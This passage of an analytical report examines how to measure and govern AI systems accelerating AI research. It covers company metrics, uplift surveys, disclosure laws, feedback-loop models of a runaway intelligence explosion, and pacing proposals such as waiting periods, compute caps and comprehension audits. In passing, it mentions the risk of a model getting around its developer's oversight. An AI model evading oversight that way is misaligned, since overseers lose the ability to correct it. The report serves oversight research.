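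Anthropic also runs a fixed test on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, a doubling every 2.7 months. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and that they do not mean real training runs 52 times as fast. The test is useful for comparing models, but it is still a benchmark, though a private one, and it covers the kind of work AI does best, with a fixed goal and a score to track.

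Choosing the next step in an investigation is closer to the work people still do. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course in real research sessions between January and March 2026. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

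Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which its researchers had chosen badly, so this result does not mean that Claude now has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, at which the human's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The samples are also small. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Even so, this is one of the few published measures of a skill that could be the last bottleneck, and it is well worth repeating with every new model.

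Anthropic has said less about oversight. It reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck and that an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful result for a new tool, but it doesn't show how many defects get through today.

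### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that the company's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth. Emberson fitted trend lines with breaks to this spending and found rapid recent growth, as reported in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

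AI use is not a good measure of research output, because use that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and research output could not plausibly grow that much. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. (OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) puts the increase at 56-fold.) The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much, but is unlikely to have done 13 times as much legal work.

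A sudden change in use may still be informative. Willison (2026) noticed that daily spending per researcher stayed at around $150 into July, then climbed steeply to about $600 by late August. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, internal records showed the arrival of a powerful new model before its release, as supporters of the second view hope they will. But OpenAI published the chart only in September, after the release, so the public got no advance warning.

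OpenAI's most quoted figure measures how long its agents run, not what they achieve. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this is 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, including agents that other agents started. That is roughly one agent running day and night for every researcher. Fortune (2026) presented the figure as a striking detail of how AI is accelerating the company's research, but six hours in which an agent makes no progress add as much to the total as six hours in which it solves a problem.

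The report has some better evidence. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI points out that its available compute had also grown a lot. Fewer researchers were asking for help in one of the main internal support channels, apparently because agents now solve those problems. Agents' success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

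OpenAI also sorted agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a tiny fraction. This is only weak reassurance, because planning could remain a tiny share of output even if agents did most of it. A decision about what to research next may take a paragraph, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. The survey of high-stakes decisions would be a better way to find out how much of the planning agents do.

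The same report shows that companies can publish compute data when they want to. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A company-wide total would have hidden almost all of this shift.

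On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), adding sections on how researchers divide their time and on OpenAI's own version of the ECI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems, the software that runs finished models. A single average would hide these differences, and the step agents do worst may limit the pace of research.

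### Surveys and trials of how much AI helps

The most direct approach is to ask researchers how much faster AI makes them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI.

A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 gives good reason to doubt such answers. In it, 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but people may still have difficulty judging their own speed.

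METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest a material speed-up, but the method no longer gives reliable figures. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster. The trial therefore lost the tasks on which AI helps most, and the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest. Time per task is also hard to measure because many developers now run several agents at once. If a developer finishes three tasks side by side in an hour, a clock records an hour for each.

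The word "uplift" is itself ambiguous. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses Anthropic's fourfold figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He distinguishes four things it could mean:

- AI is as useful as having everyone work 4 times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- AI is as useful as having 4 times as many equally skilled employees. This is worth much less than the first, partly because some steps have to happen one after another.
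- Last week's work would have taken 4 times as long without AI.
- AI does some large fraction of the work, such as three-quarters of it.

Greenblatt considers a fourfold gain in the first sense very unlikely. His own low-confidence guess is about 1.55, and he would expect full automation much sooner if he came to believe the higher figure. To convert such a gain into overall progress, he uses this formula for the speed of AI research:

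research speed = labour speed^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With the same compute, a labour speed of 4 makes research about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, so AI progress as a whole would be about 1.75 times as fast. His own guess for labour speed is 1.55, which would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. The exponents are uncertain too. He finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and across that range a labour speed of 4 would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

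The disagreement affects estimates of how close Anthropic is to a dramatic acceleration. The company had estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing, or 40-fold if the survey figure is taken literally. Greenblatt puts the requirement at about 5.3-fold. He also complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey. Anthropic has since described the sample and the question, said it expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, and referred readers to a technical document for the method. It still calls the overall claim plausible.

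Part of the gap may come from work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's normal work. METR (2026) tried to account for this in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, which asked how much more value they created with AI rather than how much time it saved. This is a better question, but the answers still depend on people's own estimates. Greenblatt suggests that outside organisations survey or interview employees and give most weight to those who understand the different meanings of uplift.

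### What the law requires

Almost all of these figures are public because a company chose to publish them. Toner and colleagues explain that such disclosure is patchy because collecting the data takes effort, much of it is commercially sensitive, and companies have reasons to share whatever supports the story they are telling investors.

In the US, the most relevant rule is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). As Chan and colleagues note, it requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of these assessments. But a developer can describe its approach without reporting how much of its research is automated. SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, which matters because older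 protections mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous acceleration might be legal.

The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, and a code of practice adds further commitments for developers. Toner and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the code and SB 53 "do little" to reveal the indicators they propose. They add that the Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, which is where a runaway would probably begin. The UK has no dedicated AI law, so its government depends largely on what companies agree to share.

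OpenAI says that governments should require it and other companies to publicly track progress towards self-improving AI. Many participants in the CSET workshop also wanted more transparency but disagreed about whether it should be compulsory. Some with government experience said that companies already shared useful information informally, and that strict rules might lead company lawyers to restrict it. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies give detailed reports to governments and general ones to the public.

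Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but a government would need each company's own figures to notice AI research accelerating out of control at one of them. If five companies started with equal internal use of AI and one doubled its use while the others stayed the same, the total would rise by only 20%.

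A much simpler disclosure would be the date a company first uses each model internally. The gap between that date and the release date would show how far the public data lag behind, and Toner and colleagues list it among the easiest indicators to collect.

### When a metric becomes a target

Any of these numbers can become unreliable once outsiders use it to judge a company. A company that wants investment has a reason to overstate how automated its research is. Chan and colleagues warn that a company that fears government intervention may understate it.

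OpenAI's automated "research intern" is an example of a target that a company set and judged for itself. In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced the goal of having one by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had succeeded by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement may well be fair, but the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. The same report shows that even on tasks only four to eight hours long, people stepped in on most of the successful ones.

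A legal limit would give companies stronger incentives to game the measures. If a rule capped the share of decisions that AI makes, a company could have a person approve everything within seconds. If it capped the number of escaped defects, the easiest way to comply would be to look less hard for them. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines of code, which is partly why lines of code have been a comparatively reliable measure there.

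Using several metrics together makes this kind of gaming harder. A company can report that people approve every large training run, but records of their time would show whether they spent an hour or ten seconds on each decision. The comparison works only if someone outside the company can check both the report and the records. Chan and colleagues propose that independent organisations collect some of the data, using the same definitions at every company. METR's 2026 study inside Anthropic was a step in this direction, though the published version has redactions.

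## Third view: measure the strength of the feedback

The third view is that people should directly measure how much AI's research work improves the next AI. Automation metrics only measure how much work AI does, and a company can automate most of its research and get only a one-off speed-up. Without extra chips or staff, progress keeps speeding up if each improvement leads to a larger one and slows down if each leads to a smaller one. The critical value is the strength of feedback that separates these two cases, and a company can pass it long before anyone notices a change of pace. Cunningham and colleagues call estimating the strength of the feedback and tracking it over time "arguably the most important empirical exercise" on the subject.

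### One equation, three outcomes

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the critical value with a toy model. AI does all the research, and the number of chips never changes. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AI researchers. New ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers, and the outcome depends on how many more.

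| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | β | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | −0.58 | Progress fizzles out |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 0.42 | Runaway |

The β column comes from a single equation that covers all three rows:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+β)

A is software efficiency, here meaning the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do. Its starting value is 1. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and c sets the initial pace. β is the strength of the feedback minus the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of c · A^β, so the sign of β decides what happens:

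- If β is below zero, the growth rate falls as A rises. A keeps growing, but more and more slowly. At β = −0.5, for example, it eventually grows with the square of time.
- If β is zero, the growth rate stays at c and A grows exponentially.
- If β is above zero, the growth rate rises along with A. The solution is A = (1 − βct)^(−1/β), which becomes infinite at time 1/(βc).

Each doubling takes 2^(−β) times as long as the one before. In the runaway row that factor is 0.75, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 8 months. Real software would hit some limit first, so the equation must stop applying at some point.

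The equation also shows why it is hard to tell when β crosses zero. Suppose efficiency has just doubled in six months. If β is −0.05, the next doubling takes 6.2 months, and if β is +0.05, it takes 5.8. Growth keeps slowing in the first case and accelerates without limit in the second, but the next doubling times differ by less than two weeks.

### From research to β

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from a research production function, an equation that gives the output of research from its inputs. In the notation used here, their model has three parts:

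- research input = labour^α × experiment compute^(1−α)
- dA/dt = constant × research input^λ × A^(1−b)
- labour = constant × A

α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. λ is below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The last line holds because AI does all the research, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI workers. With experiment compute fixed, substituting the first and last lines into the middle one makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λα−b). Therefore:

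β = λα − b

Forethought's r compares the same two quantities as a ratio:

r = λα / b

So β is above zero exactly when r is above 1. r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions are α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, which make λα 0.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their central estimate of r as 1.2. That implies b = 0.25 and β = 0.05, the nearly invisible case above. Their range for r runs from 0.4, where each doubling would take 37% longer than the last, to 3.6, where each would take 14% less time.

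Researchers can estimate r before AI research is fully automated by using human research effort as a stand-in for AI's. Forethought compared how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For computer vision, this gives an r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After allowing for improvements these figures miss, such as new capabilities, Forethought put r for AI software at about 1 to 4.

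It then halved that range to 0.5 to 2, because in the past the supply of chips grew along with the number of researchers. Some of the progress credited to researchers may really have come from the extra experiments. This one adjustment turns a probable runaway into an open question. (How far labour can replace experiments is a large dispute of its own.)

Ord (2026) objects in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that equations of this kind treat feedback as instant. In practice, an improvement has to go into a new model, which people or AI must train and test before it can help with research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into a year, so progress can't become infinite in finite time, however much each generation improves on the last.

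It can still be fast. If a generation takes three months and successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, the total gain in a year is 1,024-fold. But β alone is not enough for a warning, because the same β is far more urgent with a generation time of a month than with one of a year. Someone has to track both β and the generation time.

Ord also points out that a model of efficiency describes growth in the supply of AI labour, not in intelligence. He treats the model as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on improving its intelligence.

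### Multiplying round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback into links that people can measure separately. They draw AI research as a graph in which each arrow runs from an input to an output. An arrow's strength is an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%.

Their basic graph has two loops. One runs from today's efficiency straight to the pace of new discoveries, and captures whether past progress makes further progress harder or easier. In the other, the core loop, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up discovery. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to find its strength, then add the two strengths. Acceleration sustains itself if the total is above 1.

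As an invented example, suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.4, and that in the core loop a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8% and a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The core loop's strength is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding the direct loop gives a total of 0.8, so progress would keep slowing down without more chips or staff. If AI became twice as useful for discovery, the core loop would rise to 0.8 and the total to 1.2. The total equals 1 + β, so β would rise from −0.2 to 0.2.

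The elasticities can also fall, which could end an acceleration soon after it starts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. A second tenfold reduction saves only another $4.5 million. A company that measured the feedback during the first improvement would badly overestimate how long the acceleration could last.

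A feedback loop can also be strong in some fields and weak in others. AI might rapidly get better at optimising algorithms but not much better at anything else. Progress in algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate, but most of the economy would barely change.

### The rough calibration

For their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in ECI points and rearrange the condition into three factors:

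return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is about 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5, the number of ECI points gained with each 2.7-fold rise in effective compute. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the middle factor must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. The feedback therefore sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

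The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. If the gain has since reached the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff survey, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9% (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Even 9% is probably too high, because under Greenblatt's formula a fourfold gain in labour works out at only about 5% per point.

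However, the average return over 16 points may differ greatly from the return on the latest ones. If the gain went from 1 to 2 over the first 12 points and from 2 to 4 over the last four, each early point raised it by 6% and each recent one by 19%, well above the threshold. The average would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Their result is therefore better evidence that the feedback has been too weak on average since early 2025 than that it is too weak now.

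In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calibration also leaves out a financial feedback loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, include such loops in a model of the whole economy and find that growth becomes explosive once AI does only 13% of tasks in every sector. This figure depends on assuming that the tasks left to people never hold back the rest. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this, and they consider such bottlenecks important.

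### The data that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish to replace these guesses. The most useful are:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast efficiency is growing
- research spending, divided into staff, experiments and the running of AI for research
- trials that give some researchers a more capable model than others, since most existing studies compare AI with no AI
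- AI's results on real problems in training language models, working alone and with people
- managers' estimates of how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both

A company's spending breakdown could provide a direct measure of the strength of the feedback. If the company divides its budget well, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so 1% more of an input that takes 10% of the budget raises research effort by 0.1%. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that a model one ECI point better is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the old one. If running AI takes 10% of research spending, each point then adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort. For each point to add 15%, running AI would have to take at least half of the budget.

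That would be a clear threshold to watch for, although it comes from combining two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share at any company.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists face a similar problem. A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Above 1, an outbreak grows by itself, and below 1, each chain of infections dies out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines an equivalent for AI research:

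R = χ × a / σ

Here, *a* is the gain in later research productivity from an improvement in AI's research ability, before any losses. χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, review and training. σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If *a* is 0.6, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, then R is 1.2. If reviewers fall behind and χ drops to 0.4, R falls to 0.96 and the feedback no longer sustains itself, even though the AI is just as capable.

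If feedback is instant, R is the same ratio as r, with χa in place of λα and σ in place of b. Burtsev adds a delay of one development cycle, which limits how quickly an advantage can multiply but doesn't change the critical value. With R at 1.1 and a six-month cycle, an advantage grows by at most 10% every six months and takes more than three years to double. A company seeing growth that slow could easily mistake the start of a runaway for ordinary good progress.

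It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat fast progress as proof that the feedback is self-sustaining, because progress below the critical value can also be very fast. For example, if a disease has a reproduction number of 0.8 and 1,000 infected travellers enter a country in each generation of infections, each group of travellers leads to 5,000 cases in all, including their own. Twice as many travellers would lead to twice as many cases, but the disease would still die out if the border closed. In AI research, people, money and chips correspond to the travellers. In Burtsev's basic model, adding more of them speeds up progress without changing R, so no speed proves that the feedback has become self-sustaining.

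Burtsev simulated five scenarios that differ only in *a*. AGI here means AI that is competent at many kinds of task, and ASI means AI that is substantially better than AGI. The peak values of R follow from Burtsev's formula.

| Scenario | Peak R | Years until AGI | Further years until ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above critical | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
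| Temporary take-off | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose the other values to produce different kinds of behaviour, so these scenarios are not forecasts. But they show that whether R is above or below 1 doesn't separate safe from dangerous. With smooth scaling, R never gets near 1, yet ASI arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. In the weakly critical scenario, R rises just above 1 and drops back before AGI, as new ideas become harder to find, but AGI still arrives in about half the time.

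Measuring one company may not be enough either. For example, an improvement at one of two rival companies might lead to further improvements worth 0.7 of the original at the same company and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. If the same were true of improvements at the other company, each would look safely below the critical value of 1 when measured alone, but the total would be 1.1. A regulator would need data on both companies and on how much each learns from the other.

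Epidemiologists can count cases and trace contacts. To track feedback in AI research in a similar way, a company would have to measure how much a particular improvement sped up later work and how much of that gain reached the next model. Burtsev also calls for measuring how long the development cycle is, how much harder research is becoming, and how improvements transfer between companies. There is currently no direct estimate of the strength of the feedback or of how fast frontier research is getting harder.

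### An earlier attempt to test for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus had already looked for early signs that computers were about to make growth accelerate without limit across the whole economy. Whether they will depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces labour easily enough, capital takes a growing share of income and growth speeds up, even if the rate of innovation stays constant.

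Nordhaus derived six predictions that could be tested against data. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, two of them were that productivity growth should be speeding up, when in fact it was slowing, and that capital's share of income should be heading towards 100%. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* reports that the data contradicted four of the six. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100.

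Unlike the methods in the newer papers, this approach uses national statistics that already exist, so no company has to disclose anything. But such statistics would probably not reveal runaway progress inside a few AI companies until the resulting products had spread through the economy. The tests also describe the structure of the economy at the time, and AI could change that structure.

### What can be estimated now

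Tadepalli has made the most thorough attempt so far to estimate the feedback with current data, using a model that sets two conditions for a runaway instead of one. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI gets done per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same number of AI workers must cover more tasks. A runaway therefore requires the returns on both to be above 1.

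The capability return is probably high enough. Tadepalli estimates it from the growth of METR's time horizon and from how long research tasks take people, and gets 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, and four estimates of efficiency growth are quite different. The table shows each one divided by Tadepalli's estimate of staff growth, about 2.4-fold a year.

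| What the estimate measures | Growth in efficiency per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition models to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training language models, without gains that depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

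The first estimate measures the right thing, because running costs determine how many AI researchers a company can afford, but it relies on a few open models over a short period. The last estimate removes gains that grow with the size of the model, which might stop if the supply of chips stopped growing, and this reverses the conclusion. The return also depends on the figure for staff, going from 0.80 to 1.44 across Tadepalli's range for that figure with no change in efficiency growth.

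Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values, and 49% of them led to a runaway. That share depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of a runaway. A more useful result is that learning the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to a runaway, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

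Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is just as sensitive to this number. They assumed that efficiency triples each year. If it grows tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold falls from 15% per ECI point to about 7%, and the 9% estimate is already above it. If it only doubles, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the threshold is 24%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, now that companies run so many agents. If effort grows ninefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises from the original 15% to 31%.

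Some of the error comes from the models themselves. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could hold back AI researchers no matter how many there are. It also leaves out the possibility that AI could become much better than people at choosing what to research, except as a gain in efficiency. And it measures growth over different periods, using data since late 2022 for staff and from April 2024 to November 2025 for running costs.

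Still, knowing which side of 1 r is on matters less when the true value is close to 1. With Davidson and Houlden's figure of 0.3 for λα, if one doubling took six months, an r of 1.07 would make the next only about two and a half days shorter. Davidson and colleagues also note that growth just above the critical value could take many decades to explode. The worrying possibility is an r of 2 or more combined with a short development cycle. Current data can't rule out an r that high, and data that could would be valuable even if they didn't show which side of 1 the true value is on.

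## Fourth view: set limits in advance instead of waiting for an alarm

The fourth view is that AI research should slow down or stop at limits agreed in advance, whether or not anyone has detected an acceleration. Its supporters accept that nobody knows how strong the feedback is and see that as a reason not to wait for a better estimate. Measurements are noisy and lag behind events, and a company under pressure can usually find a harmless explanation for a worrying one.

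In *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Lifland and colleagues are confident that companies should slow down sharply once AI has fully automated software engineering. But they warn that by the time everyone agrees this has happened, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Companies' safety policies also contain thresholds, but these mostly depend on tests of what a model can do. The newer proposals add limits that an inspector could check more directly, such as a model's age.

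### Amodei's checkpoints and waiting period

The best-known proposal comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

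The second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. In the summary by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it would work roughly like this:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, not only before release.
2. Government testers, or private ones with a licence, test the model. Outside evaluators also work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees, much as supervisors do at banks.
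3. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, the company may train or deploy it only if safety and security have improved to match. The testers have the power to block both releases and internal training.
4. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, the company has to wait before using it to improve the next.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days and exempts work on safety and security. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), presents the gap as a sign of pressure from investors, who want new models quickly. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" and reports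 that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a company's lead. Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

### Limits on compute and on the age of models

Lifland and colleagues published their plan in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research. The plan would start with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, then replace it with one of two longer-lasting limits.

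One such limit is a cap on the computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. The company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research, including training. Auditors inside the company would check the records and check that it wasn't training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outside, since either would let it do research with compute that officially served customers.

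Safety research is harder to audit because much of it also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that auditors check whether the company has published the results and most of the code, rather than judge whether the work counts as safety research. A company that used the compute reserved for safety on capabilities research would pay for all of the work and share the benefit with its rivals. But too much openness could discourage researchers from experimenting on the company's best models, so the safety minimum would start at 5% while auditors worked out which details could stay secret.

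The plan's modelling assumes that safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, making the effective total 10%. Suppose a company previously used 50% of its compute for research, so the cap is a fivefold cut. Under the formula Greenblatt used for research speed, research would slow to about half its previous pace if the supply of labour stayed the same. If AI did all the labour and had to run on the same reduced compute, research would slow to a fifth of its previous pace. The company would still earn money from the compute it had to sell to customers.

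The alternative is an age rule, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research. Auditors would have to inspect a model's work and decide whether it was AI research, which Lifland and colleagues think is feasible with some practice.

A compulsory wait sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. The table compares the proposed waits. Its last two columns show how far the newest model that researchers may use would be behind the company's best, first if the ECI keeps rising at its recent pace of 15.5 points a year and then if it rises twice as fast.

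| Wait | Most generations possible in a year | Points behind at the recent pace | Points behind at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic now) | 26 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 6 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | 4 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | 1.3 | 11.6 | 23 |

A 14-day wait is too short to stop a runaway, though it gives staff some time to examine a new model before it starts work on the next one. A nine-month wait would be a real constraint, and it would become tighter as progress sped up, even if nobody detected the change. People who doubt that a runaway is coming might accept it for this reason, since they would expect it to do little harm. Companies would also probably release models before using them for research, so public test scores would no longer lag behind internal use.

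### Comprehension audits

A runaway, by definition, outpaces people's ability to understand it, and an audit could test that understanding directly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that researchers explain their work to independent auditors, and that the work stop if they can't explain it. Approval alone is not enough. The paper quotes an OpenAI researcher who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

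Auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, either at random or because, judging by the records, nobody had looked at it closely. They would study the code, experiments and decisions before notifying the people responsible, and would give them too little notice to cram. In a meeting of about 90 minutes, those people would explain how the work was designed, why they made the main choices and how it could fail. They could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. Between them, they would have to know every important part of the work. They would not have to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field as a whole understands.

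The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure, and a single critical gap means failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release and internal use of every system that depended on the work, until its staff could show that they understood that work. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its right to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases.

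A sample of audits can reveal a widespread loss of understanding. If a fraction *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits this takes:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
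| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

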